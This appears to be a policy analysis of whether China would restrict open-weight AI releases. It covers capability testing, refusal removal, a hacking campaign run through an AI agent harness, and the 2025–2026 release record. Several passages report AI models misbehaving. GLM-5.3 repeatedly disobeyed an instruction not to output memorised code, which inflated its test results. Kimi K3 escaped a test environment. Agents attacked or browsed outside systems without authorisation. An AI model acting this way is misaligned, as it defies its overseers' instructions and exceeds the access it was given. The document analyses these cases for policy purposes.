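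Testers can learn more by asking experts to mark the model's answers, or by giving the model a failed laboratory procedure and asking what went wrong. The most convincing test would be a trial in which novices carry out harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills. Some would use the new model, while others would use ordinary search and the best existing open model. If the group using the new model did much better, the release would add to what an attacker can already do.

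Shen reports that Anthropic restricted Mythos amid warnings that its reasoning could make biological weapons technically easier to develop. To show that an open model had reached the same level, testers would need to test both models in the same trial and find that they helped novices about equally. High marks in a biology exam would not be enough, because much of the difficulty of developing these weapons lies in practical work that exams don't cover.

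Such trials are slow, and small ones prove little. Suppose 8 of 40 novices succeed with search and 12 of 40 succeed with the model. The model may have raised the success rate by half, but a difference of four people could easily be luck. A larger trial needs more people and laboratory space, and could take far longer than the two weeks for which Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. To finish before release, testers would have to start with an intermediate version while the model was still in training, then check whether the finished model was stronger.

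Governments and developers also have good reason to keep the results secret. Beijing would therefore learn less from watching American models than it can in cybersecurity, unless the two governments shared results privately. To know when models became dangerous in this way, a Chinese regulator would probably need its own biologists and access to models before release.

### What others can do with the weights

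Even a careful test measures the version the developer plans to upload. After release, attackers can train it further, remove its refusals, connect it to better tools or run it more often.

Z.ai's models show how much additional training can improve a model's ability to exploit software flaws. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to carry out tasks, according to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*. Z.ai says this more than doubled the scores on exploitation benchmarks. In July, GLM-5.2 had not achieved code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Within weeks, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on the same benchmark. An evaluator who found GLM-5.2 safe would have been right about that version but would have missed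 what more training could bring out of the same base.

A criminal group might not have been able to do the same, because Z.ai has researchers, training data and computing power that few attackers can match. A foreign intelligence service might have similar resources, and so might another AI company, which could then publish its own version. Neither would need to pay for the original training run, usually the most expensive part of making a model.

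Removing refusals is much easier. Anthropic weakened GLM-5.3's refusals while preserving most of its other abilities, and several developers released modified versions within days of its launch. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in safeguards in place and describes the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

Better tools can also make a model more capable than it appeared in tests. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not tune its set-up to get the most out of each one. An attacker who works with a single model for months has time to do that.

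Open models are also cheap enough to run again and again. AISI estimated that one run of its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the same money would buy about 71 attempts with V4-Pro. Kimi K3 completed the attack only once in ten attempts, but an attacker might try it on 20 similar networks. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be

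1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%

Real networks differ, and defenders may notice the first attempt and warn others, so the true figure could be much lower. Even so, officials should not dismiss a danger just because a model usually fails.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by looking for what has changed, but it can't find an unknown flaw in the original this way. Irregular then forbade GLM-5.3 to output remembered code, and the model repeatedly did so anyway. A tester who checked only the answers would have overrated the model's skill and missed that it was ignoring instructions, which is relevant to the risk of losing control of AI.

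A regulator could reduce these errors by testing each candidate model as an attacker would use it. Testers would remove the refusals, train the model further on material related to the danger, give it good tools and allow many attempts, with a budget similar to that of the attackers they fear. They would set tasks that the model could not have memorised. Officials could then require a safety margin for methods not yet invented. The size of that margin would be partly guesswork. Even Z.ai, which knew GLM-5.3 better than any outside tester could, said the model's cyber ability grew "faster than we expected".

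## Which incidents could change Beijing's mind

An incident might persuade officials to stop a release even if test results don't. Vinh Nguyen thinks a major incident could well end the most advanced open releases, but Webster calls China's response to AI incidents a "known unknown".

An incident nearly always comes too late to stop the release of the model that caused it, because other people already have the weights. Officials can only withhold the next model. Before they do, investigators have to trace the harm to a particular model and report it to someone who can block releases. That person may accept that a Chinese model caused the harm and still see no point in withholding its successor, if attackers could do much the same with the weights they already have.

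### An attack on Chinese systems

An attack that shut down part of the Chinese power grid would give leaders an obvious reason to act. They would hear of it quickly, since the CAC's rules, in force since November 2025, require operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious incident within an hour. But investigators could take months to find out which model the attackers had used, and might never know unless the attackers had left their instructions or software behind.

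The response would also depend on whom officials blamed. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the National Time Service Center, which produces the country's standard time. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026) reports that the foreign ministry was still using the case against Washington the following August. The US agency has stronger tools than any Chinese laboratory publishes, so withholding a Chinese model would achieve nothing against it, while public accusations and better defences make sense. The case for a halt would be much stronger if a criminal gang had carried out an attack by running a downloaded Chinese model on rented servers.

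Webster considers it entirely possible that cyber threats will one day lead Beijing to favour control. Even after an attack by such a gang, though, officials would probably start with a security review of models due for release and require developers to reduce the models' offensive abilities, which Chinese companies have already begun to do. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training data balances cost and effectiveness well, but that no method can eliminate the risk. A ban would become more likely if attackers restored the missing abilities and used them inside China, because officials could no longer assume that a weakened model was safe enough.

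### An attack abroad traced to a Chinese model

On 17 October 2026, a hacking group that the American security firm CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China began a campaign that relied mainly on DeepSeek's model. In 11 days the group targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, according to CrowdStrike findings quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms providers and American companies in the defence, nuclear and semiconductor industries.

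The hackers used ARTEX, a Chinese security-testing program that its author had put online in July. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* describes it as a harness, which gives a language model tools such as a command line, keeps a shared record of discoveries and divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. ARTEX has no AI model of its own. A person still directed the campaign, in Mandarin. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike said a human hacker typically types up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500. CrowdStrike believed the hackers had broken into about 140 of their targets, but it confirmed what they did afterwards at only nine.

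CrowdStrike described one intrusion into a Greek government body, and ProtoThema's news report *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ* sets out the steps. The human operator gave an AI agent a file taken from the body's mail server in 2022, which contained digital keys that apparently nobody had replaced since. The agent used them to forge an administrator's credential and read people's mail. It found the settings for the organisation's private network in one user's sent messages and combined these with a key leaked in May 2024 to get inside. CrowdStrike did not name the victim, but ProtoThema connects the case to a breach at the Greek foreign ministry. Greece's cybersecurity chief, Michalis Bletsas, attributed that breach to a known Chinese group, according to ProtoThema's *Greek Foreign Ministry cyberattack linked to known Chinese hacker group* (2026).

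A patient human with the same stolen keys could have followed those steps. *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft, which has watched several other groups use ARTEX, says the framework introduces no new attack techniques. The campaign is therefore good evidence that a Chinese model can help hackers attack many more targets at once, but weak evidence that it lets them do anything they couldn't do before.

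It is also unclear whether the hackers needed open weights. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Vapor Panda may have saved money by running models on its own servers, which would have required the weights. If it paid for DeepSeek's API instead, a ban on publishing weights would have made no difference. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' own machines, according to Freedom Bunker's *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), a polemical article that quotes the bureau's advisory. But ARTEX also works with American models, so hackers who lost access to new Chinese models could have used those instead.

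### How Beijing reacted to the hacking reports

Beijing does not seem to have commented publicly on CrowdStrike's findings, but it has responded to similar claims. On 4 November a foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, rejected a British warning about Chinese hackers' use of AI. She accused Britain of smearing China without evidence and called for new international rules under the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims*. Two weeks earlier, after the US barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek's products, she had objected to it "overstretching the concept of national security", in the words of Global Times' *China consistently opposes overstretching concept of natl security*.

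After these denials, announcing a halt in response to an attack abroad would look like an admission. If officials did act, they would probably do so privately or describe the measure as routine export management.

CrowdStrike's linking of the hackers to China matters a great deal, because a government has good reason to stop foreign criminals from using its companies' models against other countries, but much less reason to inconvenience hackers who work for it. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 said in August that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, and that DeepSeek was a favourite. If TeamT5 is right, parts of the Chinese state benefit from the misuse that foreigners complain about. They could get weights privately, so they don't depend on public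 releases, but they have no strong reason to press for a halt either.

The commerce ministry's draft ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code came out the day before the Vapor Panda campaign began, so it was not a response to that campaign. Earlier attacks may have influenced the draft. iTnews reports that Google's researchers had seen several groups use ARTEX since late August.

What happened to ARTEX also suggests that officials were not greatly alarmed. Its author withdrew the code in October because of the misuse, but *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox 2026) found several people still distributing copies. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of ARTEX and began selling access to a professional version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks, and security companies have legitimate uses for such a tool. But a company that expected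 trouble from the authorities would hardly have publicly claimed the program just after reports of its use against foreign ministries.

A more harmful attack might get a different response, especially if criminals caused deaths in a country whose friendship Beijing wants. Officials would want proof that the attackers had used a Chinese model, which is often missing. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI tools had enabled a late-November cyberattack on Britain's welfare ministry, but he did not describe how the attackers had used them (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) notes that the government had not publicly identified the tools. In another case, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Iran had used "a Chinese model" to knock out refrigeration in French supermarkets, but he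 offered no evidence, and Chinese state media denied it, according to Freedom Bunker.

After an attack abroad, Beijing would therefore most likely issue a public denial and privately ask developers to weaken the next model. Foreign bans might do more to change Beijing's mind than the attack itself, because Beijing would have less to lose by withholding a model that other governments had already stopped their agencies and companies from using.

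### A biological proof of concept

Researchers could convincingly demonstrate a biological danger without anyone being hurt. They might show in a laboratory that people with little training can use a model to carry out difficult steps towards making a dangerous pathogen. Webster thinks this kind of demonstration could prompt new controls.

Beijing's reaction would depend largely on who carried out the demonstration and who heard about it. American researchers would have good reason to keep the details secret, and Chinese officials might suspect that a vague warning was meant to hold back a competitor. A private report from a Chinese institute would be more credible. It would probably go to the science ministry or the health authorities, but neither has clear power to stop a company from publishing weights, so they would need the commerce ministry or the Party leadership to act.

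Those officials could choose something milder than a ban, such as requiring developers to remove hazardous training data and ordering a specialist review of the next few models. Developers would lose less by removing that data than by removing hacking ability, since few customers would miss detailed knowledge of how to make pathogens more dangerous.

For the same reason, officials might be more willing to ban a particular model over biological risks than over cyberattacks, if they were convinced of the danger. They could block just that release if the company could not show that it had removed the dangerous knowledge.

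### A model acting outside human control

In the summer of 2026, American laboratories' AI agents attacked outside systems without authorisation. A senior CAC official then warned about such models, and the commerce ministry included the ability to escape a test environment in its October draft. Foreign incidents seem to have influenced the rules officials wrote.

Earlier incidents did not stop the next Chinese releases. When Kimi K3 broke out of its British test environment, it did not try to attack other companies' websites, Ding and Anderson note. Moonshot still published the weights of K3's successor in November. An escape in a foreign laboratory that caused no damage outside it was evidently not enough to make Beijing halt the release.

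Beijing would probably react more strongly to an incident that began on a Chinese AI company's own servers. Suppose an unreleased agent left its test environment and disrupted a Chinese bank. The bank would report the intrusion, and investigators would trace it to the company, whose engineers could shut the model down. Officials could order the company to postpone the release while they investigated, perhaps using the national security review described earlier. A temporary halt seems more likely here than after the other incidents because the victim would be Chinese, officials would have little doubt about which model was responsible, and nobody outside the company would have the weights yet.

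Whether the halt became permanent would depend on the explanation. If engineers blamed a badly configured test, officials might ask for a better test environment and then allow the release. If the model had deliberately evaded its controls and nobody knew how to stop it from doing so again, publishing the weights would be hard to reconcile with Xi's promise that AI would remain under human control.

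Officials would have fewer options if someone else's copy of a published model got out of control. They could close accounts on Chinese cloud services and stop the developer's next release, but no Chinese company or ministry could switch off a copy running abroad.

### Political use against the Party

Webster doubts that dissidents' use of an open model would alarm Beijing. He points out that surveillance makes large-scale organising traceable, that developers train models to follow some political restrictions before releasing the weights, and that China has unusually well-developed rules on censoring generative AI services. The most capable models also need expensive hardware, and anyone who built such a system would still have to use it in a closely monitored country. Finally, discontent widespread enough to overwhelm the police would threaten the Party with or without AI.

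The hardware argument is the weakest of these, since a small model on a laptop can write leaflets or imitate official notices. The surveillance argument is much stronger, because an AI model doesn't help much in getting forbidden text to millions of people.

Beijing has also tolerated the removal of political controls from a Chinese model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. Chinese companies continued to release open weights. This suggests officials did not consider an uncensored Chinese model abroad a reason to stop new releases, though it may still have troubled them.

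If activists in China used an open model in a protest campaign, the authorities would most likely target the activists and the accounts they used, and remove the modified model from Chinese platforms. They might also ask developers to strengthen their models' political training before the next release. A ban on publishing weights would considerably harm China's interests abroad and do little to stop dissidents who already had a suitable model.

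### What Beijing could learn from Washington

The American government restricted two AI models before any reported attack using them. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, it issued an order in June 2026 to keep foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around their safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic could not identify its users' nationalities in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser say the order, since lifted, was the first time the US had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to chips.

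An official in Beijing could conclude from this that a flaw in a model's safeguards can justify state action before anyone is harmed, or could draw the opposite lesson. If the same worry arose about a Chinese open-weight model, officials would have to act before the model was published.

Graylin and Rosenwasser stress the other lesson, that the order damaged foreign users' trust in American companies. Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that customers anywhere could run it on their own hardware. The company must have trained the model well before the order, but it gained from the timing. Chinese officials who saw Washington's caution help a Chinese company might hesitate to give American companies the same opportunity.

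The American and Chinese governments could also warn each other directly. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, and in October PBS News described progress on a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents that could threaten national security. If an American model unexpectedly caused serious harm, a message through the channel might reach Chinese leaders weeks before an investigation was published, perhaps early enough for them to delay the release of a comparable Chinese model.

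An American warning about an AI incident would need enough detail for China to recognise the same danger in its own models. But a full account might explain how to cause the harm, or reveal how capable the American model was. A brief message would protect those secrets but give Chinese officials little reason to overrule one of their own laboratories. A channel for such warnings seems more useful for preventing mistaken retaliation after an accident than for deciding whether to release a model.

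### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

China has punished a dangerous use of new science before. In late November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies, twin girls whose embryos he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists in China and abroad condemned him. The National Health Commission immediately ordered an investigation, and by 29 November the science ministry had told the institutions involved to suspend the researchers' work.

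Punishment and legislation took much longer. On 30 December 2019 the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison, fined him 3 million yuan and convicted two colleagues. Chinese health rules had forbidden gene manipulation of embryos for reproduction since 2003 but had not made it a crime, so prosecutors charged the three with practising medicine illegally. An amendment to the criminal law that took effect on 1 March 2021 made implanting a gene-edited human embryo a crime in serious cases, with up to seven years in prison for the worst.

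The authorities needed only days to stop He's work, but 13 months to convict him and more than two years to bring a specific criminal law into force. Their response to a dangerous AI model might be similar. Officials could call a laboratory the day after a frightening demonstration, rely on the closest existing law, and write a specific rule much later.

He Jiankui's case also supports Nguyen's view that Beijing would stop some releases but not all. The state criminalized one use of gene editing but did not abandon the field. Its motives seem to have included concern for the children and for medical ethics, and embarrassment at the reaction abroad. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive mattered, but the international condemnation clearly made it harder for the state to do nothing.

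The He Jiankui case differs from the release of an AI model because no large Chinese industry depended on gene-edited babies, and the government had not promoted them as a gift to the developing world. Officials could punish He without hurting a company they wanted to succeed. A laboratory like Moonshot has investors and millions of users, and official newspapers praise its models. Suspending He's research also prevented him from editing more embryos, whereas punishing the developer of a published model would not remove the copies already downloaded.

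### Alibaba and the Log4j flaw

On 24 November 2021 a security engineer at the cloud business of Alibaba, which now publishes open-weight models, reported a severe flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it. Log4j is free software that a great many programs use to record their activity, and attackers could use the flaw to run their own code on other people's servers. China's industry ministry learned of the flaw only on 9 December, from someone other than Alibaba.

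On 22 December the Chinese newspaper *21st Century Business Herald* reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cyber threats. The ministry would then consider restoring the partnership if the company had improved. Alibaba Cloud said it had not realised at first how serious the flaw was, and promised to manage such reports better.

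The engineer probably didn't break a rule. Regulations in force since that September required companies to report flaws in their own products to the ministry within two days, but only encouraged people to report flaws they found in someone else's. They also allowed finders to tell the product's foreign maker. The ministry still penalised Alibaba Cloud within about two weeks of learning about the flaw, which suggests that it expected large companies to do more than the regulations required.

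The suspension was a mild penalty. The ministry complained that it had been told late, but did not object to Apache fixing the software. This suggests that officials would be angry if a Chinese AI laboratory discussed a model's dangerous ability with a foreign testing institute before telling a ministry. They might then require laboratories to report such findings to the state first. That would help officials stop a release in time, but could also make companies reluctant to seek foreign tests.

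The Log4j case is much weaker evidence of whether officials would stop the release itself. Apache could repair Log4j and distribute the new version, so reporting the flaw to Apache was the best way to protect everyone, including Chinese companies. Once a model's weights are published, no one can fix every copy. A ministry that learned of a dangerous model first would still have to weigh the benefits of publishing it against the harm it might do, a decision the Log4j case never required.

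In September 2026 Chinese regulators again reacted to information that may have gone abroad. *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that might have reached Anthropic. Both companies released open models again that autumn.

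## What the releases of 2025 and 2026 show

Chinese laboratories continued to publish the weights of their strongest models in 2025 and 2026. Observers abroad repeatedly asked whether officials were about to stop them, but there is no public evidence that officials stopped any of these releases. From August 2026, however, some companies delayed, altered or withheld models in ways that a cautious government might have wanted.

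### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 persuaded other companies to publish their models. Z.ai had kept its flagship model closed in 2024, but in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang, Li Zixuan, a product director there, said R1 had changed the leadership's thinking. The company saw that it could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from its API. Li also thought that Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to publish its models to enter the American market. Officials responded to R1's success with travel advice for researchers, but they are not known to have restricted the weights.

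Alibaba kept its best Qwen model closed, and Webster recalls in Transpacifica that by the spring of 2026 he and others had wondered whether this was an early sign of a clampdown. In April DeepSeek published V4, and Moonshot and Z.ai also released open models. Webster took this to mean that Alibaba had made its own business decision.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June and published the weights three days later. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) reports that Z.ai's own benchmarks put the model within a point or two of the best closed models on long coding tasks. Three weeks after the weights came out, Reuters reported the commerce ministry's talks with Z.ai and other companies.

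Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July, nine days after that report. On 18 July, the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 before Moonshot had published the weights. So at least the city's officials knew about the planned release and were proud of it. That month, The Wire China suggested that limits on open weights "may now be necessary". Moonshot published the weights anyway on 27 July, along with some of the software it uses to run the model efficiently, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

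The July talks evidently did not stop open releases, but the ministry may still have been planning limits, since two of Reuters' sources said these might apply only to future models. K3 was well behind the best American models in cyberattack tests, so officials who would block a truly dangerous model could still have allowed K3's release. The release is harder to explain if Beijing withholds weights to protect a lead, because K3 topped a coding leaderboard when Moonshot published its weights.

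### What changed between August and November

On 17 November, Ding and Anderson of Bloomberg reported that leading Chinese developers were releasing models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and that Alibaba had launched its new flagship model without publishing its weights. The table gives the dates of the main releases from June onwards.

| Model | Service opened | Weights published | Reported precautions |
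|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 13 June | 16 June | None |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 16 July | 27 July | None |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 14 August | Late August | Two weeks of safety testing, and warnings to affected software projects |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 23 October | 4 November | Cyber material removed from training |
| Hy4 (Tencent) | 4 November | 20 November | Offensive cyber material excluded from training |
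| Qwen4-Max (Alibaba) | 16 November | Not published | Upgraded security measures |

After June, the companies that published weights did so 11 to 16 days after opening the service. The wait was not always for safety reasons, but it gives officials about two weeks to try a model before anyone can download it.

Officials may have told these companies to take precautions, or the companies may have guessed what officials wanted or done what suited their business. The evidence differs by company.

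Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, citing safety. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company used this time to evaluate the model with vetted security partners. Z.ai had also worked with Chinese security teams to test its systems on real open-source software, and found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. When Z.ai announced the model, only 53 of these flaws were public, and the company was still notifying the affected projects. Programmers are very unlikely to have fixed all the others in the two weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3 and use it to look for the same flaws.

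Z.ai's own caution, combined with good publicity, explains the delay better than a government instruction would. A government that had ordered the delay to protect Chinese systems would probably have asked for more time. Z.ai also named the length of the delay in advance, promising to publish the weights "soon in two weeks" (quoted in SemiAnalysis, 2026). The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, advertises the model's cyber results, which an official worried about hacking would not have wanted. The results include a score of 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5. The delay also benefited Z.ai commercially, since customers could use the model only through the company's own services until the weights came out.

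Moonshot removed cyber-related material from both the training data and the practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). The company said it did not want to push an open-weight model to the limits of offensive cyber capability. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model solved 81% of the problems, against 90.5% for a version trained without the restrictions. The restrictions therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. The comparison doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro is any worse at hacking than K3, whose weights were already public.

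Moonshot must have decided on these changes before the ministry published its proposed export ban, although Ding and Anderson present them as following it. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro only a week after the proposal appeared, and a company cannot remove material from the training data of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and retrain it in that time. It may have learned of the proposal earlier through the ministry's consultations with companies. The criticism of K3's weak safeguards in July would also have been reason enough to make the changes.

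Moonshot had financial reasons to be careful too. Mint cites Bloomberg reports that it had raised money at a valuation of about $50 billion and might list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027. A company in that position needs the goodwill of regulators and investors, and would not want its model used in a major attack. It is hard to tell how much of Moonshot's caution was commercial and how much was a guess about what officials wanted.

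Tencent limited Hy4's cybersecurity training data to defensive material, such as how to find and fix flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent's security specialists found no sign that the model posed higher hacking risks, and that its tests suggested Hy4 could not meaningfully help with harmful biological experiments. IT之家's *腾讯 Hy4 正式开源，混元 LLM 系列实现全量开放* reports that Tencent published a system card with its safety results alongside the weights. Tencent ran these tests on its own product, so they are better evidence of what the company wanted to be seen doing than of how safe Hy4 is.

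Defence and attack also overlap more than Tencent's description suggests. IT之家 notes that the permitted training material included writing "proofs of concept", short programs that show a flaw is real. Programmers need them to confirm a repair, but an attacker can often use one as a starting point for an exploit.

A recent incident had given Tencent its own reputational reason to emphasise safety. In October it disclosed that AI agents it was using to test other companies' models had browsed the web in ways it had not intended. Researchers said agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said it would strengthen its controls, and two or three weeks later it launched Hy4 with safety as a selling point. It said it had limited the model because it recognised the risks of advanced cyber and biological abilities. No public evidence shows that officials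 required the limits.

### Alibaba as a test of the explanations

Alibaba is the most useful case because it has changed its release policy more than once. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) dates its move to closed flagships to September 2025, when it launched Qwen3-Max without weights. That was before the spring 2026 model that Webster, writing in July, described as the company's first closed flagship. Around the start of April 2026, Alibaba released three more closed models in three days. It kept releasing the weights of smaller models in what it called "developer-friendly sizes" and sold access to its best models.

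Alibaba's commercial reasons for withholding its models were clear at the time. It wanted $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years and had committed $53 billion to AI infrastructure. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese media reports of a dispute inside the company in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to publish weights in full and managers cared more about API revenue. The dispute suggests that the state had not ordered Alibaba to withhold its models, since an order would have left the two sides little to argue about.

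Alibaba then published the weights of its next flagship, Qwen 3.8 Max. It apparently became more open soon after the commerce ministry reportedly called it in to discuss limits, because Webster still described its top products as closed on 8 July. Competition may explain the change, since Moonshot was about to publish a stronger model or had just done so.

On 16 November Alibaba again released its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, without open weights. In the press release, it promised only that smaller open-weight models from the series would follow soon, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026). Alibaba kept that promise on 4 December by publishing Qwen4-35B-A3B, a model designed to run on users' own machines, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

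An official order is the weakest explanation for the second closure. Twelve days earlier, Moonshot had published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters compared with Qwen4-Max's 2.4 trillion. Alibaba reported nearly equal scores for the two on a software engineering test, 75.7 for Qwen4-Max and 75.5 for K3.1 Pro. If officials thought models of that size or ability were too dangerous or too valuable to publish, they should have stopped Moonshot first. There is no sign that they hardened their position in those twelve days or had a particular worry about Qwen4-Max.

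More plausibly, Alibaba was anticipating the rules. The ministry published its draft after Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen 3.8 Max and before it withheld those of Qwen4-Max, which would exceed the proposed size limit. Alibaba also said the new model ranked sixth on a coding leaderboard, which would probably put it over the proposed rank limit. But the ministry had promised simple licensing for open releases, so fear of what officials might decide later would be a better reason to withhold the weights than fear of the paperwork. That is especially true for a company whose chipmaking unit had just applied to list in Hong Kong, as Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* notes.

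The commercial explanation still fits best. Alibaba had withheld its flagships for the same reason before any of the 2026 talks, and had offered the same mix of small open models and a large closed one. It charges $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens for Qwen4-Max, less than Moonshot's $2 and $10. If it published the weights, rival cloud companies could sell the same model for even less.

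Moonshot's licence requires any company that sells K3.1 Pro as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot can also go on selling its own API and subscriptions after it publishes the weights, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Alibaba has a much larger cloud business to protect, so two companies under the same government can make opposite choices about releasing weights for ordinary business reasons.

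### What the record can prove

A model's release shows only that officials did not stop it. GLM-5.3 is the most informative example, because Z.ai had announced its hacking ability in advance and it roughly matched Mythos Preview in Anthropic's exploit tests. Beijing evidently had no firm rule in August against publishing models that good at attacking software. But Z.ai published GLM-5.3 before the ministry proposed its ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code. The flagships that Moonshot and Tencent published afterwards do not show how officials would now treat another model like GLM-5.3, because both companies said they had limited the models' offensive abilities.

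The record also does not show how officials would treat a model that could help with biological weapons. None of these developers announced that its model could do this, so officials had no such warning to act on.

The number of releases is also less impressive than it looks. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and Tencent published seven major models among them, from R1 to Hy4. Suppose officials had stopped each one with an independent probability of 35%. The chance of all seven getting through would be

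0.65^7 ≈ 5%

These seven models are not a fair sample, because a list of published models cannot include one that officials stopped. Even a fair sample of seven with none stopped would only make it unlikely that officials were stopping more than about a third of such models.

The most visible sign of a quiet halt would be a company failing to publish weights it had promised. Moonshot published K3 a day early and K3.1 Pro on the day it had announced. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after the delay it had set, and Tencent and Alibaba also published the weights they had promised. If officials had intervened after the companies made these promises, at least one company would probably have missed its date or gone silent.

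If officials intervened before a company had promised to release weights, outsiders would not see a missed release date. Jordamøn reports that when Alibaba launched its video model WAN 2.5 without weights, more than 100 developers supported a public request asking whether it would release them. By April 2026 it had not released them. Alibaba's commercial plans are enough to explain this, but outsiders would have seen the same thing if officials had told the company to withhold the weights.

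### Forecasts and Webster's signs

None of these analysts gives a probability of a halt, and Webster cited no forecasting platform or survey in July. Kotasthane and colleagues came closest to a testable prediction, expecting graduated restrictions from about late 2028. To make a useful numerical forecast, analysts would have to specify whether a closed flagship model counts as a halt and how to treat private action by officials.

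Webster named two developments to watch for after the July talks. He also said a change of policy might come with an explicit announcement, and with companies formally complying by taking down models they had already published.

| Sign | Whether it had appeared by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A laboratory that used to publish its top model releases one only as a closed product | Yes, at Alibaba, though probably for commercial reasons |
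| Open-weight models include limits that the government required | In part: Moonshot and Tencent added limits, but nothing public shows that the government required them |
| Officials announce a new policy | In part: the ministry proposed export controls in October but promised to make open-source exports easy |
| Companies take down published models | No known case among the models discussed here |

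Alibaba technically meets the first condition because it had published Qwen 3.8 Max, but it had withheld so many earlier flagships that one more is only weak evidence of government intervention. A closed flagship from Moonshot or Z.ai would be much stronger evidence, since both depend on open release to attract users. The same was true of DeepSeek until December, when it issued a policy that lets its own ethics committee keep a model's weights private. A closed DeepSeek flagship would therefore no longer suggest that officials had stepped in.
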